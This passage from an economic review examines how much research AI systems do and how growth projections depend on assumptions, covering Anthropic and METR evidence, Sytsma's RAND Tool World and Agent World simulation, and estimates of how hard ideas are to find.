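They also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, about five times the effect of 1% more research. So if AI increases both by the same percentage, most of the gain in output comes from the added labour.

These figures understate research's contribution in two ways. Companies buy more capital partly because of new technology, but the official method attributes the resulting growth to capital. With a labour share of 0.6, the 0.4 points from research would eventually raise labour productivity by 0.67 points a year, or 35% of the total.

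Research is also much smaller than the rest of the economy. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on private research and about $17 trillion on labour, so 1% more research costs $10 billion and 1% more labour costs $170 billion. On Erdil and Barnett's own figures, a dollar of extra research adds more than three times as much to output as a dollar of extra labour. Most AI workers could still end up in ordinary jobs and create most of the value, even if the first million would do more good in research. But a company captures only part of the benefit of its research, so it may earn more by using its AI workers elsewhere.

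Epoch AI also doubts that AI research can accelerate on its own. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If σ were the same between researchers and experiments, and the two had equal weights, unlimited researchers could raise research effort only about fivefold. They concede that AI research may be different, but add that software libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated much of researchers' work without causing an explosion. This is a reasonable objection to a σ of 1, under which every such advance should have had a lasting effect. It is weaker evidence about agents that can carry out whole projects, since agents were much less capable when the article appeared.

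Their last argument is about the order in which AI will automate jobs. They listed 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of them, including just one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling samples, operating equipment and directing studies. An AI that could do all this could already do most ordinary jobs, so they expect widespread automation before AI takes over research.

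So far, the order has been different in AI research. Agents in OpenAI's research organisation already work more hours than its people. In contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. AI research is done on computers, many of its results are quick to test, and its salaries are high enough that even expensive AI workers are worth using. Erdil and Barnett's argument is much stronger for medicine and other laboratory sciences.

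If this pattern continues, AI could do nearly all software research while doing only a few percent of the work in the rest of the economy, as in the six-year scenario. The outcome would then depend heavily on hardware research, which combines both kinds of work. Engineers design chips on computers, but they need laboratories and factories to develop new ways of making them.

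## Measuring how much research AI systems do

Any forecast of AI's effect on growth requires an estimate of how much research AI does. In the equations, this is ψV, where ψ is AI effectiveness and V is the number of virtual researchers. The product is enough to calculate research effort today, but a forecast requires separate values for ψ and V because extra chips raise V while better models raise ψ. Companies publish neither, so economists have to infer them from other figures.

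### Why the measures diverge

| Measure | What it is evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | V at one moment | Agents may sit idle or repeat each other's work |
| Hours run | V over a period | An hour spent waiting for a program counts in full |
| Tasks completed | ψV for the tasks counted | Tasks differ in size and value |
| Time saved | ψV for work people would have done | People might never have done the work |
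| Faster overall progress | Research effort, R | More compute or a new method can have the same effect |

Suppose a project takes five weeks of coding followed by five weeks of experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 weeks instead of ten, so the pace of research rises only 1.8-fold. Even if coding took no time, the pace would only double. A laboratory could truthfully report the same change as a tenfold speed-up in coding, 4.5 weeks saved per project, or 82% faster progress. The gain would be larger if the programmers used the weeks they saved to help with the experiments.

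Time saved is especially easy to overstate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude model made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have been done without AI, so the fixes did not save anyone four years.

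### 950 agents for 21 hours

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 19,950 agent-hours. If an agent-hour equals a human hour and a working year has 2,000 hours, the 950 agents did about as much work as ten researchers do in a year. This estimate does not adjust for how good the agents are at research.

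The equality is doubtful. A biologist would write a program to search the databases and then study the most promising results, which might take months rather than the ten years of reading them by hand. Some of the agents probably also duplicated each other's work. But an agent reads and writes code much faster than a person, so an hour of its work could equal several hours of a person's. The search was equivalent to one year of human work if ψ = 0.1, and fifty years if ψ = 5.

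A better measure would be the time experts need to reach the same result. Another team may have made the same discovery that Anthropic reported. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

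Both points matter for measuring the agents' contribution, but neither changes the number of agent-hours. If people narrowed the search, the 20,000 hours leave out some human labour, and the agents deserve less of the credit. If the Copenhagen team had already made the discovery, the search duplicated research and added less to the stock of ideas, A.

### The same problem for people and agents

In one experiment, Anthropic gave people and AI agents the same AI safety problem, which was to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work.

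Even here, ψ depends on how effort turns into results. If the two researchers worked 80 hours in total, they gained 0.29 percentage points an hour and the agents 0.12, so ψ is 0.42. The last points are usually harder to gain than the first, and if each hour of work closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap, ψ is 1.3.

The agents' compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, compared with $100 an hour for a researcher paid $200,000 a year. At either value of ψ, the agents cost less for the same amount of research effort. The comparison covers only part of the research, since people chose the problem and designed the scoring. Anthropic also says the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

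### Research effort as a weighted average

Cunningham and colleagues avoid converting agents into people. They measure how fast research effort grows by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by what a company spends on each:

growth of R = S_H × growth of H + S_E × growth of E + S_V × growth of V

H and E are again human researchers and compute for experiments, but V here is the compute that runs AI workers. S_H, S_E and S_V are their shares of research spending, and the growth rates are in log units. As in the section on computing power, using these shares as weights assumes that companies minimise costs, so that an input's share of spending measures its effect on R. If a company misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares reflect that mistake.

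Suppose staff and experimental compute triple in a year while compute for AI workers rises tenfold. If AI workers account for 5% of spending, research effort rises 3.2-fold, hardly more than the threefold rise without them. If they account for 30%, it rises 4.3-fold. The spending share therefore matters as much as the growth in AI use, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share.

Another method is to adjust the growth in total research spending for changes in input prices. If spending triples while prices fall by 20% on average, research effort rises 3.75-fold. This method needs a price index for AI research, which does not exist. An ordinary index would not work because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

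The other data have gaps too. Published staff totals do not separate researchers from other employees. Estimates of how companies divide their compute leave out salaries, so they do not show what share of all research spending goes to experiments. Since 2024, few companies have disclosed their training compute, so recent gains in algorithmic efficiency are uncertain. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track researcher numbers, the uses of their compute, and capital's share of research spending, all of which they consider fairly easy to record. They also recommend tracking how researchers spend their time. For commercially sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as industry totals.

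### Where the 15% threshold comes from

The earlier comparison of an estimated 9% with the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration relies on these incomplete data. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (one log unit) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

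The 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so the average over the whole period may understate the gain per point for the latest models.

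Their paper also cites research on the trade-off between training and running models, which allows a separate check. That research implies that one index point raises AI effectiveness, ψ, by about 16% to 35%. The effect on R is smaller because AI workers are only one input. For a point to raise R by 9%, AI workers would have to account for roughly 30% to 60% of research spending. That is hard to believe for a period that began with OpenAI's coding agents using 1% or less of its research compute. Either the survey figure is too high or the trade-off, which comes from a 2023 study, no longer applies.

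### Surveys and counts of code

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gave 1.4 to 2 times.

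People are poor judges of how much AI raises their productivity, and Anthropic itself cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate the gains. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the company's survey of model use, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Taken at face value, a fourfold gain means that each person's agents do the work of three more people. Anthropic does not publish how many hours its agents run. ψ would be about 1 if they ran 3.1 workdays for each human workday, as OpenAI's did in August, and 3 if they ran only one. With 3.1 workdays and METR's lower survey range, ψ would be between 0.13 and 0.32. Publishing agent-hours alongside each survey would remove much of this uncertainty, although it would not correct any errors in the survey answers.

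Counting code avoids relying on people's judgement of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa argues in a July 2026 note for METR that the increase still implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers under standard economic assumptions. Similarly, if coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If the two are harder to substitute, the gain is smaller.

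Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with only high-level human supervision also rose, from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, work done in sequence would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up the other 74%, but people have to check more of its output. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

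### Experiments

An experiment can compare the same kind of work with and without AI, so it doesn't rely on people's guesses about what they would have done without it. METR's 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers found that AI made them less productive. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about agents that work for hours on their own. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that measures how much productivity rises with each improvement in AI, a quantity needed to check the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

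Other experiments test AI on its own. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The result shows a large rise in ψ for this task, but the exact speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. The goal and scoring were also fixed in advance.

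Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's actual next step. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model the previous November.

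This sample favours AI because Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI could still be useful for catching mistakes, but the test does not show that it generally chooses better than researchers. The improvement between models is stronger evidence than the 64% figure.

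### Inference from trends

The most direct evidence of a faster overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

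Other reasonable analyses of the scores put the pace of progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. For well-specified tasks, METR estimates that the pace has about doubled, but would not be surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

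Faster AI progress is not enough to show that AI systems are doing more of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research behind it. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

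Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

The estimate already matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the policy's threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

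### From faster progress to research labour

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), concludes from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with the most aggressive settings, their previous model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

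Two steps explain the difference. AI capabilities improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, algorithmic efficiency has risen about threefold a year and training compute four- to fivefold. If compute keeps growing at that rate, algorithms have to improve 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. Algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as labour. With the allocation model from the section on compute, in which labour has a weight a, and with λ = 1 and experiments at their usual level, research labour would have to rise as follows:

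| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed, a = 0.7 | Labour needed, a = 0.5 | Labour needed, a = one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 times | 7.1 times | 19 times |
| 2.4 | 4.3 | 8.1 times | 19 times | 80 times |

The rows correspond roughly to METR's range of 1.3, 2 and 3, with 80% of each acceleration due to AI. The fourfold gain in labour from Anthropic's survey fits the middle row only if a is about 0.7, but AI companies' heavy spending on compute suggests a lower a. This mismatch could arise because the gain has grown since March, because AI also makes experiments more productive, or because METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high. At present, the estimate of 1.7 leaves ψV uncertain by more than a factor of four.

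A faster pace is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. AI could double the rate of progress once and then not raise it again. Whether the acceleration continues depends on how much each new improvement in AI adds to research effort, and a single estimate of today's speed-up is not enough to determine that.

### Research outside AI companies

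Estimates of V apply fairly easily to other fields because the chips that run AI workers at a software company can also run them at a drug company. Estimates of ψ are harder to transfer because ψ depends on the work. Much of the evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica doubts how far it applies to messier real-world work.

Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, says that any claim about AI's effect on a research field requires knowing what share of the tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much progress depends on the remaining tasks. DeepMind's GNoME system proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew, and its AlphaFold system predicts protein shapes. Both greatly speed up a difficult task, but a promising material or a protein's shape is often the start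 of a research project, and somebody still has to find out whether it is useful.

The same AI system can speed up work much more in one field than in another, depending on how much of the work is done on computers. Suppose AI makes computer work fifty times as fast. A software project that is 80% computer work becomes 4.6 times as fast, but a drug development project that is 10% computer work becomes only 11% faster. Chan and colleagues also note that AI may learn more slowly in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world can be slow, noisy and expensive.

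Time saved can understate AI's contribution to laboratory research. If a laboratory can test 100 materials a year and 2% are useful, it finds two a year. If AI chooses better candidates and raises the success rate to 10%, the laboratory finds ten, even though each test takes as long as before. A trial that recorded only hours would miss this fivefold gain. Counting the candidates AI proposes would exaggerate the gain, because most are never tested.

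The most useful measure for work of this kind is the number of validated results per year and per dollar, with and without AI. Anthropic's enzyme search does not yet provide such a figure. The agents finished in 21 hours, but as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do.

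## How far projections move when the assumptions change

Growth projections would differ widely even with a precise measurement of how much research AI does today, because they also depend on how a model combines AI with human researchers and on the assumed difficulty of finding new ideas. The effect of each assumption is easiest to see when only that assumption changes.

### The same economy under six assumptions

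Suppose λ = 1, β = 3.1, the number of human researchers grows by 1% a year, and compute grows by 30% a year, both compounded continuously. Each virtual researcher needs a constant amount of compute, so the number of virtual researchers, V, also grows by 30% a year unless something else limits it. In the long run, A's growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort, R, divided by 3.1.

The last two columns show what happens within 20 years if A initially grows by 0.9% a year and AI, in the cases that include it, initially contributes as much to research as people do.

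| Assumption | Long-run growth of R | Long-run growth of A | Growth of A after 20 years | A after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1% | 1/3.1 = 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| Fixed total of posts, growing 1% | 1% | 1/3.1 = 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1% | 1/3.1 = 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3 |
| Equal-weight multiplication | (1% + 30%)/2 = 15.5% | 15.5/3.1 = 5.0% | 4.1% | 1.7 |
| Perfect substitutes | 30% | 30/3.1 = 9.7% | 9.1% | 2.6 |
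| Perfect substitutes, ψ rises one-for-one with A | 44.3% | 30/(3.1−1) = 14.3% | 13.1% | 3.5 |

If the total number of posts is fixed, or if σ is below 1, extra compute cannot raise the long-run growth of R. In the last row, R grows at 30% plus g, the growth rate of A. Then 3.1g = 30% + g, which gives g = 14.3%.

The long-run growth rates differ by a factor of 44, although β is the same in every row. After 20 years, the levels of A differ by only a factor of three.

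A 20-year projection also depends heavily on how much AI contributes at the start. If virtual researchers begin with 1% of the effort of human researchers instead of an equal amount, they need about 16 years to catch up. Under perfect substitution, A is then growing at 2.4% after 20 years instead of 9.1%, and has reached 1.25 times its starting level. That level is lower than under equal-weight multiplication, where a 1% increase in V raises R by 0.5% from the first day. Switching from a product to a sum can therefore lower a model's forecast for 2045 even while nearly doubling its long-run growth rate.

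### Tool World and Agent World

The most detailed published comparison of AI as a tool with AI as an additional worker is Sytsma's simulation for RAND. It covers the years 2025 to 2045 and includes the production of goods as well as research. In "Tool World", AI only helps people:

Y = K^0.35 (AN)^0.65

R = (1+ψ)H

In "Agent World", AI systems also work on their own and can fully replace people:

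Y = K^0.35 [A(N + ωW)]^0.65

R = H + ψV

Y is output, and K here is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, not compute. N is the number of human workers, W is the number of AI agents in production, and ω is the output of one agent relative to that of one human worker.

The number of agents is proportional to the stock of compute. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on compute. The price of compute falls by 15% a year, to a floor of 1% of the 2025 price. It would not reach that floor until about 2053, so the floor does not affect the results. By 2045, a dollar buys 26 times as much compute as in 2025.

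Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also raise the number of agents each unit of compute supports. Sytsma uses this to represent agents that help to build more agents. A unit of compute supports 26 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025 at the strongest setting, and 1.4 times as many at the weakest.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a different combination of values from these ranges:

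| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Research gain from AI tools (ψ in Tool World) | 0.1–0.9 |
| AI effectiveness in research (ψ in Agent World) | 1–20 |
| Output of an agent relative to a human worker (ω) | 1–10 |
| Agents per unit of compute | 0.00001–0.01 |
| Share of output spent on compute | 0.3–10% |
| First year in which agents can multiply faster | 2026–2030 |
| Response of agents per unit to the compute price | 0.1–1.0 |
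| Change in the difficulty exponent as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Share of output saved and invested | 20–30% |

The upper limit for ψ in Agent World is 10 in the main text but 20 in the parameter table and the appendix.

Other parameters are the same in every run. Human researchers begin as 0.5% of the workforce and their share rises by 1.8% a year, while population growth slows from 0.7% to 0.5%. The number of human researchers therefore grows by about 2.4% a year. Without AI, productivity initially grows by 0.9% a year.

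Two of the choices bias the results in opposite directions. One is the assumption that an agent is at least as productive as a person in both research and production (ψ ≥ 1). Surveys and usage data from AI companies are compatible with a ψ well below 1 for present systems, and Sytsma acknowledges that current systems may fall below the range. The range therefore leaves out a period in which many weak agents work alongside people.

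The range for agents per unit of compute may be much too low. Sytsma starts from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and multiplies it by an average working day of 5.7 hours, which gives about 2 × 10^19 operations per agent-day. The unit of compute is a petaFLOP-day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so one unit should support about four agents for a day. The highest value in the range is 0.01, so even in the most favourable runs an agent needs about 400 times as much computation as the brain estimate implies. Sytsma does not explain the difference.

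### What the 1,000 runs show

| | Mean growth of output | Median growth of output | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, but the median gap is 2.6 points. After 20 years of compounding, output in 2045 is on average about 3.6 times as large in Agent World as in Tool World. At the median growth rates, it is only about 1.7 times as large.

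A few extreme runs account for much of the average. Sytsma reports that output in some runs is several orders of magnitude larger in Agent World. One run with a thousandfold difference adds 1 to an average over 1,000 runs, so three such runs could account for most of the 3.6 average. The median better reflects what the model implies for ordinary parameter values.

In about 2% of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World, by about 0.1 points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents that are too few or too inefficient. A more specific reason may be that Agent World's research equation omits the help people get from AI tools, although the model's description says both worlds have it. If there are hardly any agents, research effort is H in Agent World and (1+ψ)H in Tool World. Including the tools in both worlds would probably remove most of these cases.

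Tool World's small advantage over the economy without AI is harder to reproduce. The average value of ψ in Tool World is 0.5, so research effort is 50% higher throughout. With a β of around 0.5, the equations imply that this alone would raise output in 2045 by about 7%, before counting any extra capital. The reported figure is only 3%, possibly because the initial productivity growth of 0.9% already includes some help from AI, which would leave less for the tools to add.

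Sytsma also estimates how large Tool World's benefits outside the model, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. With future output discounted at 8% a year, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times GDP in 2025. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives more weight to the runs in which agents add little. Both figures count only the years to 2045, and if the difference in growth continued after that, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

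In the median run, reaching the date of faster multiplication one year earlier is worth an estimated 60% of GDP. But the calculation moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth unrelated to agents. The same formula would give a value of about 20% of GDP for an economy that grew by 2% a year with no agents, so roughly a third of the 60% comes from ordinary growth.

Other projections extend well beyond both worlds. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%. In the mildest of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, which is not far from Tool World. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, output becomes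 infinite within six years, which is far above Agent World's average.

### Which parameters matter most

To find out which parameters account for the gap between the two worlds, Sytsma trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then shuffled the values of one parameter at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents per unit of compute mattered most. AI effectiveness in research and the share of output spent on compute were also highly predictive, and the other parameters mattered much less.

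This ranking partly reflects how wide the ranges are. The number of agents depends on agents per unit of compute multiplied by the amount of compute, so a tenfold increase in either has a similar effect. But the range for agents per unit spans a factor of 1,000, compared with 33 for spending on compute, 20 for ψ and 10 for ω. A parameter can therefore rank first because it has a large effect on growth, or because researchers know so little about it that they try very different values.

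Better evidence on how much compute an agent needs would narrow these projections more than better evidence on saving rates. This does not mean that compute per agent is the most important influence on growth in general, because these runs hold other possible influences fixed. They assume that agents can do every task, so the share that only humans can do is always zero. They also keep the elasticity of substitution between people and agents constant.

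### The surge above 90%

Sytsma also grouped the runs by the share of researchers who are AI agents. When that share was below 25%, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. When it was above 90%, the gap became very large by 2045. Sytsma concludes that there is a threshold and that an economy that only partly integrates AI agents into research may get only a fraction of the benefits.

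Much of this pattern follows from the definition of a share. With s as the virtual share, V/H = s/(1−s). In the additive form, research effort relative to humans alone is

R/H = 1 + ψs/(1−s)

At ψ = 1, this simplifies to 1/(1−s).

| Virtual share, s | Virtual researchers per 100 humans | Effort relative to humans alone, ψ = 1 | Effort relative to humans alone, ψ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
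| 50% | 100 | 2 | 11 |
| 90% | 900 | 10 | 91 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 100 | 991 |
| 99.9% | 99,900 | 1,000 | 9,991 |

Sytsma points out that raising the share from 50% to 90% increases growth far more than raising it from 10% to 50%, although both are increases of 40 percentage points. At ψ = 1, the first multiplies research effort by 5 and the second by 1.8. Each additional virtual researcher adds the same amount of effort, but each additional percentage point takes more virtual researchers than the last, so effort rises faster as the share grows, with no threshold at 90%.

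The top group also includes both economies with ten times the research effort of humans alone and economies with thousands of times as much. The economies with the most research effort can dominate the group's average growth rate, so the average is a poor guide to growth in an economy that has just passed 90%.

Another problem with treating the share as a cause is that it is an outcome of each run. Sytsma did not vary it while holding everything else constant. The share is high when compute is plentiful and each unit of compute supports many agents, and those conditions also put many agents into production.

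The number of AI agents needed to make up 90% of researchers depends on how the agents divide their time between research and production, which Sytsma does not specify. If they divide it as people do, they also make up 90% of all workers. Production then has at least ten times as much labour as it would with people alone, which raises output about 4.5-fold immediately and tenfold once the capital stock has caught up. If all the agents work in research, they reach the 90% share when they number only about 4.5% of the 2025 human workforce, and none of them produce goods. The same share of researchers could therefore lead to very different growth in output.

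The economic feedback loop, in which output pays for the compute to run more agents, is also at full strength once agents do nearly all the work in production. Because compute prices are falling too, growth keeps accelerating even if research adds nothing.

Some evidence suggests that production accounts for much of the surge. In the runs above 90%, productivity growth falls around 2040 and then recovers to only 1.4 times its initial rate by 2045. If the initial rate is 0.9%, productivity is then growing about 1.3% a year, far too little to explain a gap of 15 percentage points or more in output growth. However, Sytsma also reports that productivity (A) reaches about four times its initial level in these runs, which requires average growth of about 7% a year. The two results are compatible only if the initial rate is not 0.9%, or if productivity grew very fast before 2037.

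The ranking of parameters, however, suggests that research matters too, because AI effectiveness in research predicts the gap between the worlds much better than ω, the productivity of agents in production. Running the model with agents only in research, and then only in production, would show how much each contributes.

The size of the surge is also uncertain, because Sytsma gives three different figures for the growth advantage of economies above 90%: more than 15 points a year in the introduction, 25 or more in the summary and more than 30 in the results. Sytsma's summary on RAND's website also gives 25.

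Part of the confusion may come from mixing two measures. The text describes the advantage as a difference in average growth over the whole period, but the note to the figure describes it as a difference in growth from one year to the next. The advantage could be 30 percentage points in 2045 and much smaller on average. If it were 30 points in every year from 2025, Agent World's output would end up more than 170 times as large as Tool World's.

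### How hard ideas are to find

The exponent for idea difficulty is another source of uncertainty. Sytsma writes the flow of new ideas as R × A^φ, up to a constant, and sets φ at 0.45. In the equation as printed, existing knowledge makes researchers more productive, and β is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. But Sytsma describes a positive φ as the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

That description could also mean that the flow of ideas is proportional to A^(−0.45), in which case β is 1.45, or that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−0.45), in which case β is 0.45. The last reading fits the remark that φ = 0 gives Romer's model, where β is 0.

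The simulation probably used a β close to 0.5, judging by its results without AI. In that case, Sytsma reports that productivity grows by an average of 1.1% a year over the 20 years. If the number of human researchers increases by 2.4% a year and productivity growth starts at 0.9%, a β of either 0.45 or 0.55 gives an average of 1.1%. A β of 1.45 gives 1.0%, and a β of 3.1 gives 0.9%. These differences are small enough that rounding makes this a weak test. Sytsma also writes that productivity growth slows over the period, which cannot be right if it starts at 0.9% and averages 1.1%.

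The estimates by Bloom and colleagues do not support the β of about 0.5 "in various industries" that Sytsma attributes to them. In a 2017 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the whole economy, 0.2 for computer chips, between 0.9 and 1.8 for firms, and mostly between 2.5 and 7.2 for crops. No estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.9. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) later ran checks with different measures of researchers' wages in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They found 2.5 and 2.6 for the whole economy, and no value close to 0.5.

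Other papers take a much higher number from the same research. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the published economy-wide estimate of 3.1, so each increase in AI output adds less to productivity growth as productivity rises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also starts from 3.1 but lowers it to 2.4 to allow for duplicated research.

The table repeats this section's opening comparison for all four values of β. The last column shows how much A would rise over 20 years if research effort grew by 30% a year from the beginning and A initially grew by 0.9%.

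| β | Humans alone | Equal-weight multiplication | Perfect substitutes | ψ rises with A | A after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.2% | 34% | 67% | Explosive | 63 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8% | 28% | 55% | Explosive | 40 times |
| 1.45 | 0.7% | 11% | 21% | 67% | 7.5 times |
| 3.1 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 9.7% | 14.3% | 3.2 times |

With only human researchers, β makes little difference to the 20-year forecast. Productivity grows by 1.1% a year at a β of 0.45 and 0.9% at 3.1. A model can therefore match recent history with either value, but the two forecasts for A differ by a factor of nearly 20 once research effort grows quickly.

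The simulation covers little of this uncertainty. The difficulty exponent, β, changes only when agents take over research, and by at most about 0.02. Yet Sytsma finds that moving the limit of this change by 0.01 shifts the growth gap by nearly one percentage point in the middle of the range and by up to three at the extremes. A wider range for β would have been more informative than most of the variation in the runs. It would probably reduce Agent World's average growth, though not in proportion, because agents in production would still add to output directly.

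A β of 3.1 is less certain than its frequent use suggests. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) fits the idea production function to Bloom and colleagues' data for 1948 to 2014 and estimates β at 5.4, with a standard error of 2.5, and λ at 1.3, with a standard error of about 0.8. The estimates are imprecise because research effort and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. The 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating β from λ.

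The ratio λ/β is more certain. Its estimated value is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, as long as λ is positive. Using 0.25 instead of the 0.32 implied by β = 3.1 and λ = 1 lowers long-run growth under perfect substitution from 9.7% to 7.5%, and one standard error in either direction gives a range of roughly 6% to 9%. These differences are much smaller than the difference between using a sum and using a product.

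*Estimating Idea Production* cannot reject, at the usual level of confidence, the possibility that research effort has no effect on productivity (λ = 0, p = 0.13). If λ were zero, adding researchers, whether people or machines, would not speed up discovery. Few economists believe this, and there are good reasons to expect research to matter, but those reasons come from outside this data set. The data alone cannot show that multiplying the number of researchers would multiply the flow of ideas.

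### What Tritsaris varied

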